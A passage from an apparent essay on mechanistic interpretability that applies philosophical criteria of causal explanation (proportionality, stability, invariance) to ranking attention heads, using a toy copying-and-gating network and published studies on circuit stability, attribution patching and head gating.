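For the toy network, the program could be "store the name in the prompt, then output it". With the gate on and the names in each pair of prompts chosen at random, the accuracy is 100% if the stored name corresponds to A. If it corresponds to the backup head B, patching B changes nothing, and the outputs agree only when both prompts contain the same name, which happens 25% of the time. Accuracy therefore has to be well above 25% to be evidence that a component corresponds to the stored name. If the gate varies as usual and is on in 90% of the base prompts, the accuracy for A falls to 90%, because the program has no gate and outputs a name where the network outputs "the".

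The test also detects a description that is too coarse. A program that stores only the pair a name belongs to, and chooses between the two names at random, agrees with the network half the time. But the test does not detect a description that is too fine. A program that stores both the name and the tense but uses only the name would score 100%, just like the simpler program. Interchange intervention accuracy therefore tests only half of proportionality, and the researcher has to check for unnecessary detail separately.

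In a real model, nobody knows in advance which activations correspond to which values of a variable, so researchers usually have to learn a mapping between them. If that mapping can be arbitrarily complex, the test can become far too easy. For example, a layer might have a different activation for every prompt and, for each possible output, some activation that produces it. A lookup table could then match each setting of the program's variables to an activation that happens to produce the output the program predicts. Almost any program could pass this way, perhaps even on a network with random weights that could not do the task. The result would come from the lookup table, much as it comes from the list of foxes, floods and earthquakes in Franklin-Hall's example.

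Researchers often rule out lookup tables by allowing only simple mappings, such as those that assign each variable to a direction. This assumes that networks store information in directions, so a network that stored it some other way would fail the test unfairly. Researchers can also test the mapping on new prompts, which a table of memorised examples would not cover, or repeat the procedure on an untrained network to see how much of the score remains. These checks make a high score more convincing but leave open how much complexity to allow in a mapping.

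Some hypotheses would fail even without limits on the mapping. No mapping could make B pass while A carries a name, because no activation of B changes the output.

### Whether the coarser cause does more

Some philosophers hope to use proportionality not only to choose descriptions but also to show that a mental state, for example, can cause things in its own right, so that its effects are not due solely to the brain state that realises it. Christian List and Peter Menzies argue that the mental state is often the more proportional cause of what a person does, and is therefore the better candidate for being the cause.

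Gebharter and Eronen tested this argument on small invented models. In one, a brain state has four equally common values, of which two realise one mental state and two realise another. A later mental state depends only on the earlier one. The results resemble those for head A. The earlier mental state has a perfect score as a cause of the later mental state, while the earlier brain state scores 0.5. The two scores are reversed when the effect is the brain state underlying the later mental state. With different probabilities, the earlier brain state can also be the more proportional cause of the later mental state, so settling the question requires looking at the actual system.

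The mental state is sure to do at least as well if every way of realising it has the same effect. Gebharter and Eronen think this condition is fragile, because it fails if one brain state leads to the effect with a probability of 0.70 and another with 0.69. Small differences like this must be very common in a system as complicated as a brain, and presumably in large neural networks too.

Their main result is about control, which they measure by $I(\hat C;E)/H(E)$, the share of the uncertainty about the effect that the cause accounts for. The brain state fixes the mental state, so we can learn from the brain state anything about the effect that we can learn from the mental state. The mental state, as the coarser cause, can therefore equal the brain state on this measure but never exceed it. In another of their examples, the mental state is slightly more proportional, with a PROP of 0.085 compared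 with 0.069, but it accounts for only about 16% of the uncertainty, compared with about 20% for the brain state.

They conclude that proportionality does not give higher-level causes any power of their own. It also does not make higher-level explanations better, if a good explanation is one that answers many questions about what would have happened under other conditions. At best, higher-level explanations do as well as lower-level ones. In the copying head, then, the four names control the output as fully as the eight patterns do, but no more so. The names are a better description because they leave out the tense, but this does not give the head any extra influence.

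### Saying what matters

One explanation for why we prefer the coarse description, even if it gives no more control, is that proportionality is about communication. According to the survey of proportionality, Thomas Bontly suggests that it comes from Paul Grice's maxim that a speaker should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. If you say that the bolt snapped suddenly, people will assume that the suddenness mattered. If it didn't, you have misled them, even if what you said was true.

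Cei Maslen objects that the more specific claim may not be more informative. "The snapping caused the collapse" may imply that a gradual snapping would also have been enough, whereas "the sudden snapping caused the collapse" does not. Maslen thinks an overly specific claim is faulty because it suggests the wrong contrast. Here it contrasts a sudden snapping with a gradual one, when the relevant contrast is between snapping and not snapping.

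In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) argue that several recognised virtues of explanations emerge from the way speakers and listeners reason about each other. In one of their examples, Alice explains her tan to Bob by saying that she has just been in Rome. This is a good explanation if Bob can work out that it was sunny and that she spent time outside, but a poor one if he knows that it rained all week.

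The communicative view fits the copying head well. A researcher who reports that "pattern five in head A caused the model to output Anna" implies that pattern six would have caused a different output. If patterns five and six both stand for Anna, "A carried the name Anna" is the better report, although both reports describe the same head.

Listeners may also prefer a description that loses some information. Kinney and Lombrozo point out that we say "smoking causes lung cancer" even if some brands of cigarette are slightly more dangerous than others. By Woodward's 2021 standard, a claim that mentions the brand is more proportional, but the difference between brands is of no use to someone who wants to avoid cancer, because they will not smoke any of them. Another of their papers, *Evaluations of Causal Claims Reflect a Trade-Off Between Informativeness and Compression*, treats both proportionality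 and stability as a matter of how little information a simpler claim loses.

Woodward replied that the descriptions in his own examples lose almost no relevant information. Temperature and pressure, for instance, capture nearly everything about the molecules of a dilute gas that matters to its other large-scale properties. He agreed that people often accept some loss for the sake of simplicity, but doubted that there is one correct rate for trading information against simplicity.

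Gebharter and Eronen's score allows some loss of information. Suppose two equally common activation patterns produce "Anna" with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.69. Merging them loses less than a ten-thousandth of a bit of information about whether the output is "Anna" and removes nearly a whole bit of irrelevant detail, so PROP rises. But the formula fixes the weight given to the lost information, and a particular user may care about it more or less. For example, an engineer would want to keep the two patterns separate if all of a model's rare failures came from one of them.

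### Ranking descriptions or ranking components

Franklin-Hall distinguishes two ways of comparing causes. The first compares separate causes, such as a wet road and an angry driver, which can both contribute to a car crash and can each be present without the other. The second compares descriptions of the same thing, such as a car's speed described as 50 miles an hour or as more than 30, where the first description cannot be true without the second. Proportionality applies to the second kind of comparison, which includes comparing the eight patterns with the four names, or a head with the parts inside it. Comparing head A with head G is a comparison of the first kind.

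A researcher can still calculate PROP for two separate heads. Suppose a larger network chooses among eight equally common names. Head J selects one of four pairs, and head K selects a name within the pair. J has 2 bits of influence and K has 1. If the researcher describes J by its four useful states and K by its two, J scores 0.67 and K scores 0.33. But if the researcher leaves J's activations ungrouped and counts 1,024 patterns, J's score falls to 0.18, below K's, even though the heads and their influence on the output have not changed.

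It would be fairer to remove the irrelevant detail from both heads before comparing them. If no irrelevant detail remains, then $H(\hat C\mid E)=0$, the joint entropy equals $H(E)$, and

$$\text{PROP}=\frac{I(\hat C;E)}{H(E)}.$$

Proportionality can be measured as a component's range of influence divided by the output's entropy. For components compared on the same task with the same output entropy, this measure gives the same ranking as range of influence alone. So proportionality either repeats that ranking or reflects how the researcher happened to group the activations.

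Proportionality is therefore a way to rank descriptions of a component, including descriptions of smaller units and the larger units that contain them. It is most useful before any ranking, when a researcher has to decide which activations count as the same state. The researcher can then check this grouping on prompts they did not use to choose it.

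## Stability across background conditions

Once a researcher has decided how to describe a component, the component's effect on the output may still depend on background conditions. The same is true of genes. One mutation causes fever and muscle rigidity, but only under general anaesthesia. The mutation that causes Huntington's disease does so in nearly every environment in which a person can live. Both mutations are causes, but the second has a more stable relationship with its effect.

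Bourrat (2021), in *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally*, distinguishes stability from invariance. Stability concerns changes in the background, and invariance concerns changes in the cause itself. For example, a spring's extension is proportional to the force on it until the spring breaks. In a tougher spring, this relationship holds over a wider range of forces, so it is more invariant, even if the background stays the same. The terms can be confusing because Woodward has used "invariance" for both ideas.

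In the toy network, the output follows the copying head A for each of A's four names as long as the gate is on. Silencing A breaks this rule, which limits the rule's invariance. Turning the gate off also breaks it, but this limits the rule's stability because the change is outside A.

### Measuring invariance

Bourrat's measure uses the quantity $D(c)$, which shows how far one setting of the cause moves the effect away from its usual distribution. If $D(c)$ is the same for every setting, the cause is equally informative throughout its range. $D(e)$ is the matching quantity for what each effect reveals about the cause. Bourrat takes the standard deviation of each and averages the two:

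$$V(\hat C;E)=\tfrac12\left[\sqrt{\sum_c p(c)\,\bigl(D(c)-I\bigr)^2}+\sqrt{\sum_e p(e)\,\bigl(D(e)-I\bigr)^2}\right],$$

where $I$ is the range of influence. A score of 0 means maximum invariance.

If a researcher holds the gate on and sets A to its four names equally often, each name gives 2 bits and $V$ is 0. If the researcher adds silence as a fifth, equally common setting, each name still gives 2 bits but silence gives 0, and $V$ rises to 0.4 bits.

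Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz had treated invariance and range of influence as equivalent, and Bourrat offers a counterexample. One gene has six equally common variants and produces three types of hair, with two variants for each type. It has 1.58 bits of influence and a $V$ of 0. Another gene also has six variants but produces four types, two of them from a single variant and two from a pair. Its influence is higher, at 1.92 bits, but it is less invariant, with a $V$ of 0.47 bits. (Bourrat prints 0.91.)

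$V$ also depends on how often each setting occurs. If the gate head G is on 90% of the time, its $V$ is 0.95 bits, because turning it off is much more informative than turning it on. If a researcher turns it on and off equally often, $V$ is 0, although the gate works in the same way. Bourrat's second measure is meant to reduce this effect. It divides the information in each pairing of a cause and an effect by $-\log_2 p(c,e)$ before taking the standard deviations. G's value is then 0.28 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, so the frequencies matter less, but a switch that is on half the time no longer counts as fully invariant. These two figures come directly from the definition, because Bourrat's worked-out formulas divide by zero when a setting fixes the effect. Bourrat doubts that any single measure of this kind can capture invariance completely.

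Both measures also leave out order and size. Suppose the size of a settlement determines which of five levels of happiness its residents report. There are 120 ways to pair five sizes one-to-one with the five levels, and $V$ is 0 for all of them, whether happiness rises steadily with size or jumps about. A real head's activations have sizes, so a researcher would probably learn more about its invariance by gradually scaling up an activation and recording where the usual effect breaks down, as one would with a spring.

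### The copying head and the gate head

The simplest way to examine stability is to calculate a head's range of influence separately in each background. A has 2 bits of influence when G is on and none when G is off. If a researcher turns G on and off equally often, G has 1 bit of influence whichever name A carries. G is therefore more stable, although A has the wider range of influence when G is usually on.

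An average hides this difference. If the gate is on for half of all prompts, A and G both average 1 bit. *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) makes the same point about populations. Two causes can be equally strong on average even if one works throughout a population and the other works strongly in some parts and not at all in others. The paper cites evidence that people prefer explanations that mention the more stable cause.

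Whether G counts as stable also depends on how finely we describe its effect. G's constant score doesn't capture how the name produced depends on A. Turning G on produces a name for all four names in A, but it produces "Anna" for only one of them.

### Breadth and guidance

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish two ways one causal claim can be more stable than another, one of which is breadth. Suppose a gene makes people take risks, and some of them go bungee-jumping. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" holds only where people can afford to jump and have somewhere to do it. "The gene causes risk-taking" is broader because it holds in all those circumstances and many others. For the same reason, the claim that G produces a name is broader than the claim that it produces "Anna".

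The other is guidance, which means stating the conditions a relationship needs. High levels of low-density (LDL) cholesterol cause heart disease, but high levels of high-density (HDL) cholesterol are mostly harmless. "High LDL cholesterol causes heart disease" covers exactly the same cases as "high cholesterol causes heart disease", but a doctor can use it to identify which patients to worry about. Likewise, "when the gate is on, the output follows A" gives more guidance than "the output follows A".

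Breadth and guidance can conflict. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a treatment that usually cures patients with one variant of a gene, but cures some patients with another variant and makes others worse. "The treatment causes recovery" covers more of the recoveries, but a doctor who wants to avoid harm needs the claim restricted to the first variant. In the toy network, the broad claim about G is enough for someone who wants to stop the network from producing names. Someone who wants to replace one name with another needs the guiding claim about A, because the patch will fail when the gate is off.

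Breadth also tends to increase along a causal chain. Pregnancy can cause a pulmonary embolism by causing a blood clot, but so can smoking, so the link from clot to embolism holds in more circumstances than the link from pregnancy to embolism. In a network, the link from a head to the output may be broader than the link from the prompt through that head to the output. Late heads also have fewer steps between them and the output, so there are fewer places where something can interfere. A ranking by stability might therefore favour late heads just because of their position.

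### What can vary around a component

At least five things can change around a network component, and stability across each would show something different.

| What changes | What stability would show |
|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | The component serves the task and not just one form of sentence |
| Task | The component performs a step that several tasks share |
| State of other components | The component's effect does not depend on particular partners |
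| Training seed | Training of this kind tends to produce such a component |
| Model | The mechanism does not depend on one size, design or set of training data |

The same component can be tested under different prompts, tasks and states of other heads. Changing the training seed, which sets the random starting point of training, produces a different network with different heads, so it tests a claim about a kind of head rather than about one particular head.

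Stability across tasks can also conflict with task selectivity, so a high score on one is no reason to expect a high score on the other. When the toy network names both people and cities, G's control of the output is stable across the two tasks, so its selectivity is zero.

### Rewording the prompt

Researchers have mostly studied changes in wording by finding a circuit for each wording and comparing the two. They usually measure the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 80 have an index of 80/120, or about 0.67.

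Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, describe discouraging early findings that a leading automated method produced different circuits when researchers drew new prompts or reworded them. A circuit's faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour it reproduces, also varied greatly between prompts. Wu and colleagues think this variation in faithfulness is largely harmless, because the most extreme scores come from how researchers define faithfulness. For example, if the model's output changes by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.74, the error is 0.06 and faithfulness is 0.93. The same error gives a faithfulness of 4 when the model's output changes by only 0.02 and the circuit's by 0.08.

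Their new way of scoring connections also made circuits vary less between samples of prompts. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit for each set and compared the circuits. Across four models and three tasks, the circuits found with the new method overlapped at least as much as those found with the older one, and often more. Some of the earlier instability therefore came from the older scoring method rather than from the models.

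Wording still affected circuits when Wu and colleagues used a better tool. They took 1,000 prompts for the same task, written in several templates, and found a separate circuit for each prompt. When GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Templates also affected the circuits for the other two tasks, and in a second small model. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase it in endless ways.

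*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports much more stable circuits in two larger and newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The models rated text, for example for grammatical acceptability, and the researchers reworded the instruction. In one comparison, the circuits found before and after rewording overlapped by 75%. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65–70%, and random circuits by less than 5%, so rewording changed the circuit no more than switching to the other half of the data did. When the researchers also renamed the labels in the prompt, overlap fell to 39–56% in one set of results.

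These findings may not conflict. Changing the instruction leaves the text the model has to judge unchanged, whereas Wu and colleagues' templates changed the sentence in which the model had to find the subject. Wu and colleagues also compared circuits for single prompts, which vary more than circuits averaged over many prompts. Even for a single request, part of a circuit can stay the same when the request is reworded. *Query Circuits* (2025) compared circuits of about 500 connections for different phrasings of one request and a circuit averaged over 1,000 requests, and found 66 connections in all of them. In a model with 30,000 connections, even two random sets of 500 would share only about eight.

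Overlap is a crude measure for ranking components, because a connection just above the cut-off in one circuit and just below it in another counts as a complete change. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) avoids this by giving every connection a continuous score and comparing the order of the scores.

Changes to a model's activations that are based on a circuit can also be more stable than the circuit itself. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits of features in Gemma-2-2B to steer the model away from unwanted behaviour. Circuits from two random draws of examples had Jaccard indices of 0.58 for sycophancy and 0.77 for a second behaviour. But the activation changes based on these circuits pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.90–0.97. Each change was an average over many features, so the exact connections in the circuit mattered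 little.

None of these comparisons directly tests whether a head keeps doing the same thing. A head could stay in the circuit but carry the name in one template and the verb tense in another. A more direct test would be to patch the same set of activations into several templates and calculate the head's range of influence in each. The researcher should also compare the outputs themselves, since different effects can yield the same number of bits, as they do for G.

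### Retraining the model

Comparing heads across training seeds is harder because it is not obvious which head in one network corresponds to which in another. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a blog post about the same study, he adds that the layer is not arbitrary, since early and late layers may have different functions. He suggests that heads in two models could correspond in what they do, when they develop, where they are, how they relate to other heads, or which weights they have.

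Trott tested this on "1-back" heads, which attend from each token to the one before it. He used nine seeds of the Pythia language model at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each of 16 points in training, he gave every model ten English stories and measured how much each head attended to the previous token. To study the heads' timing, he followed the highest score in each model, so he did not need to match individual heads.

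Strong 1-back attention consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, and one curve accounted for 95% of the variation across models and points in training. The average correlation between two models' development was 0.99 for seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models developed the pattern slightly earlier and more strongly. The position of the strongest heads varied much more than the timing. In the smallest model, for example, they were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

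This suggests that training reliably produces such heads, but not that their effects are stable. Trott measured where the heads attend but did not intervene on them, and a head can attend to the previous token without affecting the output.

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) trained a small transformer with five different seeds to tell whether a jet, which is a spray of particles, came from a top quark. They set each of its sixteen main attention heads to zero in turn and measured how far the model's confidence fell on 5,000 top-quark jets. The two most important heads scored 1.49 and 1.47, with standard deviations across seeds of about 0.05. The same six heads ranked highest with every seed, though not always in the same order. Rai and Ganguly take this as evidence that the circuit comes from the task and the data rather than the random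 starting point.

The five models agree surprisingly closely. If head numbers are arbitrary, and the most important head in the first layer is equally likely to be any of the four, the chance that it has the same number in all five models is 1 in 256. The standard deviations are also almost the same for important and unimportant heads, between 0.050 and 0.056. They should have been much larger if different heads had been mixed up. Perhaps the five models started out more alike than independent training would make them, or perhaps Rai and Ganguly matched the heads by what they do, which would guarantee some of the agreement. The value of the result depends on which explanation is right.

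Rai and Ganguly used one seed for the rest of their analysis. They tried two kinds of patching, swapping either particles between jets or whole jets. The six heads had the same order and the same signs under both. The order was different under ablation, where the head that mattered least of the six had the second-highest patching score. The two measurements disagree, but this isn't evidence that the head is unstable, because the choice of intervention is part of the experiment and not a background condition of the network.

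They also tested the six heads together on six kinds of jet, with every other head removed. The reduced model kept between 90.6% and 99.4% of the full model's score. These percentages slightly overstate how well it did, because guessing would score 0.5 on this measure. On light jets the score fell from 0.948 to 0.858, so the reduced model kept about 80% of the full model's advantage over guessing. Over all jets, 8 of 200 random sets of six heads did at least as well as the chosen six, so good performance across backgrounds is not strong evidence for these particular heads.

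### Which backgrounds count

Any component is perfectly stable over a narrow enough set of backgrounds. If a researcher uses only prompts that call for a name, the gate is always on and A has 2 bits of influence every time. The set may also be narrow by accident. If everyone with the gene for risk-taking happened to live near a bungee-jumping site, the link between the gene and bungee-jumping would look far more stable than it is. Collecting more prompts of the same kind will not reveal the problem, so researchers have to vary the background deliberately.

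The choice of backgrounds can reverse a stability ranking. Suppose the researcher uses only prompts that call for a name but also ablates other heads. A is now more stable than G, because A keeps its influence whether or not B is ablated, while G loses its influence when A and B are both ablated.

According to Blanchard and colleagues, Woodward gives more weight to the backgrounds we regard as salient and important. It matters little, for example, that a house key would not work at the bottom of the sea. Similarly, different wordings of a request matter more to most users than the simultaneous loss of two attention heads, which never happens in normal use. But which backgrounds are important depends on the purpose. Someone protecting a model against attack has to consider very strange prompts, because attackers will look for them.

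Some stability comparisons do not require judging which backgrounds matter more. Blanchard and colleagues call one relationship strictly less stable than another if it holds in only some of the backgrounds where the other holds, and in no others. Across ordinary prompts, A is strictly less stable than G, because G can affect the output on every prompt and A can only when the gate is on. Changing the set of ordinary prompts cannot reverse this ranking, though removing some could produce a tie. Real heads will rarely be so easy to compare. If one fails in French and another in long documents, the result depends on how much weight each failure gets.

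A researcher can assess stability across a narrow set of backgrounds, as long as they state which ones. Readers can use the claim "On prompts that call for a name, the output follows A" as a guide because they know where it applies. To rank components, however, the researcher needs to use the same backgrounds and restrictions for all of them. If they add "when the gate is on" to the description of A but not of G, A becomes as stable as G even though the network hasn't changed.

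## What ablation and patching scores measure

Interpretability researchers rarely score components in Woodward's terms, and most of their scores measure effect size. None of the common scores directly measures specificity, proportionality or stability, but some come close to measuring one of them.

### The indirect effect

Effect-size scores come from causal mediation analysis, the statistical study of how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, call such a score the component's indirect effect. It is the output measure in a normal run minus the same measure in a run with the component's activation replaced.

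An ablation or patching score compares only two states of a component, so a head that switches the output between two words can score as high as one that switches it among 2,000. Interchange intervention accuracy also tests a description of what the component does, which ablation and patching scores do not.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Patching every connection in a network takes a long time, because each one needs its own run. Even GPT-2 small has roughly 10,000 connections, by the estimate of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues in *Beyond Patching* (2026). Edge attribution patching avoids the separate runs by using the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure changes when an activation changes slightly. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

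$$s_{\text{EAP}}(u\to v)=\left(a_u^{\text{altered}}-a_u^{\text{normal}}\right)\cdot\nabla_{a_v}M\Big|_{\text{normal}}.$$

The first factor is how much patching would change the activation that $u$ sends. The second is how fast the output measure $M$ changes with the input to $v$. Their product estimates the change in $M$ that patching would cause, so its sign is the reverse of the indirect effect's. Scoring every connection in the network takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A researcher can then score a head by adding the absolute scores of its connections.

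*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) reports that attribution patching's estimates identified circuits better than Automatic Circuit Discovery, which actually patches the connections. The paper calls this surprising and suggests using the estimates to discard most connections before running the slower method on the rest.

The estimate can be badly wrong where the output measure is flat. Suppose an activation is 3 on the normal prompt and 0 on the altered one, and the output measure rises from 0 to 1 as the activation rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Patching lowers the measure from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero.

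*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a version with integrated gradients to fix this. It averages the gradient over $m$ inputs that blend the altered prompt with the normal one:

$$s_{\text{EAP-IG}}(u\to v)=\left(a_u^{\text{altered}}-a_u^{\text{normal}}\right)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{a_v}M\Big|_{x^{(k)}},\qquad x^{(k)}=x^{\text{altered}}+\frac km\left(x^{\text{normal}}-x^{\text{altered}}\right).$$

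The paper uses five steps. If the activation in the example changes evenly with the input, its values at those steps are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first value and 0 at the others, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. The true change is −1, and the score approaches it as the number of steps increases.

The choice of replacement activation can be easy to miss in such formulas. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which uses integrated gradients to find the connections behind language models' inflated confidence, gives the basic score as the activation times the gradient, without subtracting a replacement activation. That product estimates the effect of setting the activation to zero, which may be very different from the effect of patching in an activation from another prompt.

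Another version measures the output by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The researcher then need not name a right and a wrong answer, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, the score no longer shows whether a change favours or harms the right answer.

Range of influence is an average of $D(c)$, which is a KL divergence, so effect size and range of influence can both be measured with KL divergence. An effect-size score compares one replacement with the normal run, while range of influence compares each setting with the mixture of all settings.

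### Heads that help, hinder or do nothing

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, score all of a model's attention heads at once. They multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and adjust the gates without changing the rest of the model. The method looks for the gates $G$ that minimise

$$\mathcal L(G)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)-\lambda\sum_{l,h}\sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h}).$$

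The first term gets smaller as the model gives more probability to the correct text $y$ after the prompt $x$. The second term weakly pushes the gate of every head $h$ in every layer $l$ towards 1 if $\lambda$ is positive and towards 0 if $\lambda$ is negative, because $\sigma^{-1}$ rises with the gate.

When a gate is fitted with no pressure to keep or remove its head ($\lambda=0$), a value near 1 is ambiguous, because the model's performance might depend on the head or the head might make no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore start from gates fitted this way and fit them twice more, once with pressure to keep heads (giving $G^+$) and once with pressure to remove them (giving $G^-$).

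| Role of the head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | low | low | $1-G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+\times(1-G^-)$ |

For example, a head with gates of 0.98 and 0.05 would score 0.05 for facilitation, 0.02 for interference and 0.93 for irrelevance.

The method was applied to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In tasks on syntax and common sense, about 64% of heads scored at least 0.5 for irrelevance and about 26% scored that high for facilitation. In mathematics, 53% of heads were facilitating and 39% were irrelevant.

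To check the scores, Nam and colleagues went through the heads in order of each score and compared the model's performance with each gate set to 0 and to 1. Switching off facilitating heads lowered the probability of the correct text, and switching off irrelevant heads hardly changed it. Switching off interfering heads raised it until none were left. This confirms that the scores predict the effects of ablation, which is unsurprising because the gates already come from weakening heads and measuring the same probability.

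A comparison with activation patching gives more independent support. Heads that patching had identified as important for two groups of tasks had significantly higher facilitation scores than other heads. Nam and colleagues used each head's highest score from 10 or 20 separate fits, because a head could be facilitating in one fit and irrelevant in another.

This variation was large. Across all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one of ten fits. In syntax and common sense, fewer than 5% of heads in most models were facilitating in every fit, but in mathematics the share was 18–38%. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. A single facilitation score therefore applies to one set of background conditions, and repeating the fit gives a rough idea of how stable the head's role is.

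They also fitted gates to preserve one form of a task and destroy another, which comes close to measuring task selectivity. A model can learn to form plurals from examples in the prompt or from an instruction. With gates fitted on five other tasks to preserve the use of examples and destroy the use of instructions, accuracy on plurals fell from 98% to 92% when the prompt gave examples and from 98% to 0% when it gave an instruction. Gates fitted to do the reverse were much less selective, because accuracy fell to 0% with examples but also to 21% with an instruction.

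Causal head gating can weaken a head's output but cannot change the information in it, for example from "Anna" to "Clara", so it cannot measure the head's range of influence.

### Importance as resistance to ablation

Stochastic parameter decomposition scores parts of a network's weights instead of its heads. It splits each weight matrix into simple matrices, called subcomponents, that add up to the original. Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted the method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*.

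For each input $x$, a small additional network gives every subcomponent $c$ a causal importance $g_c(x)$, normally between 0 and 1. The method then runs the model with each subcomponent at a random strength:

$$W'(x)=\sum_c \alpha_c W_c,\qquad \alpha_c\sim \text{Uniform}\bigl(g_c(x),1\bigr).$$

If a subcomponent's importance is 1, it always stays at full strength. If its importance is 0, the method can set its strength anywhere from zero to full. Training penalises both high importance and changes in the model's output, so each subcomponent should end up with roughly the lowest strength that keeps the output close to the original.

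Importance in this sense is resistance to ablation, and like other effect-size scores it is a poor measure of how many different outputs a subcomponent can select. But it partly measures stability, because the method varies the strengths of all the subcomponents together. A subcomponent counts as unimportant only if the model can do without it while other unimportant subcomponents are also weakened or removed.

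On Woodward's account, an ablation that changes the output reveals a causal relationship. Christensen and Smith warn that ablations are "not truly causal" because components interact, but interactions only make it harder to say how much of the effect is due to one component.

The importance scores leave out range of influence, as Christensen and Smith's experiment with a small transformer illustrates. The model had to find an earlier copy of a marker token and repeat the token that followed it, which could be any of 128. Five of the six weight matrices in its attention heads needed one subcomponent each. The sixth, which carried the identity of the token to repeat, needed 11, with about five active at a time. They think this matrix needed more because one subcomponent could not distinguish 128 tokens. If so, the number of subcomponents indicates range of influence better than the importance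 of any one of them.

### Relevance without interventions

Some scores have degrees but do not measure the effect of an intervention. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, give the output a relevance of 1 and pass it backwards through the network. At each layer, a fixed rule divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, according to their activations and weights. The relevance of a path that includes one neuron from each layer is the product of the shares along it:

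$$R(n^{(0)},\ldots,n^{(L)})=\left(\prod_{l=1}^{L}R(n^{(l-1)}\mid n^{(l)})\right)R(n^{(L)}).$$

The additive version splits each path's relevance equally among its neurons. The relevance of all the neurons then adds up to 1, and a group's relevance is the sum of its members'. A researcher could therefore report that a circuit had, say, 40% of the relevance. Xiong and colleagues suggest this use but leave it to future work.

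The measure is calculated from a normal run and the chosen rule, without interventions. Xiong and colleagues used interventions only to evaluate it. They removed groups of neurons from two layers, separately and together, to find how much of the output depended on both. In a small image classifier, the correlation between this quantity and the relevance of the two groups was 0.95. It fell to 0.45 with groups from three layers, and two tests on a larger image network gave correlations of 0.53 and 0.40. These tests used the version that scores paths through several groups, so they are not direct evidence for the additive version.

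The effects of interventions do not generally add up in this way. On prompts that call for a name, the toy network loses all its accuracy if G is off and three-quarters of it if A carries a random name. These losses add up to 175% because a correct answer needs both heads.

### Gradient spectral analysis and the 26-head circuit

Zhang and colleagues propose another way to rank components without altered prompts. The method, spectral circuit analysis, has three steps:

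1. Take 100 prompts for a task, with five paraphrases of each. Calculate how the error on each paraphrase would respond to small changes in the model's weights, and average these gradients over the paraphrases.
2. For the attention heads in each layer, find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of the averaged gradients. Do the same for the blocks of neurons.
3. Score each head by its share in those directions, multiplied by how consistently the gradients for its layer's heads point the same way across prompts.

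Averaging over paraphrases favours weights whose gradients do not depend on the exact wording. This is related to stability, but a gradient measures how the error responds to tiny changes in the weights, not whether patching a head always has the same effect on the output.

Zhang and colleagues compared this ranking with six others on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Three of the other rankings came from the versions of edge attribution patching described above, two used only the size or direction of the gradients, and one was random. For each ranking, they patched heads in order from the top and measured how quickly the effect reached that of patching all the heads. This ranking performed about as well as the three attribution methods, and on four tasks it did better than all of them within the first ten heads. On three of six further tasks, it did somewhat worse than the versions with integrated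 gradients.

One of the six tasks was indirect object identification, which the toy network simplifies. Earlier researchers had found a circuit for it made up of 26 of the model's 144 heads. The top ten heads in the new ranking all belong to this circuit, as do the top ten from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

The rankings differ further down. Average precision is 1 if all 26 circuit heads come first, and about 0.18 for a random order. The new ranking scored 0.694, compared with 0.86–0.89 for the attribution methods. It placed the heads that copy the name to the output higher, at an average position of 2.3, compared with 6.3 for the version with integrated gradients. But between about the 15th and 50th places, it missed heads that detect repeated words and sequences.

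This comparison somewhat favours attribution methods, because they estimate the results of patching, which the original researchers used to identify the circuit. It also treats the 26 heads as equally correct. A method could rank them in the wrong order and still get a perfect score, as long as it ranked all 26 above the other 118.

### How effect size and range of influence can disagree

On prompts that call for a name, turning the gate G off cuts the toy network's accuracy from 100% to 0%. Giving A one of the four names at random cuts accuracy to 25%. Ablating G does more damage, so G ranks first by effect size. But if G is on for 90% of all prompts, A has 1.8 bits of influence and G has only 0.47, so A ranks first by range of influence.

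The disagreement remains when both measures use the same mix of prompts:

| Intervention, with the gate normally on for 90% of prompts | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Turn G off | 10% | 90 points |
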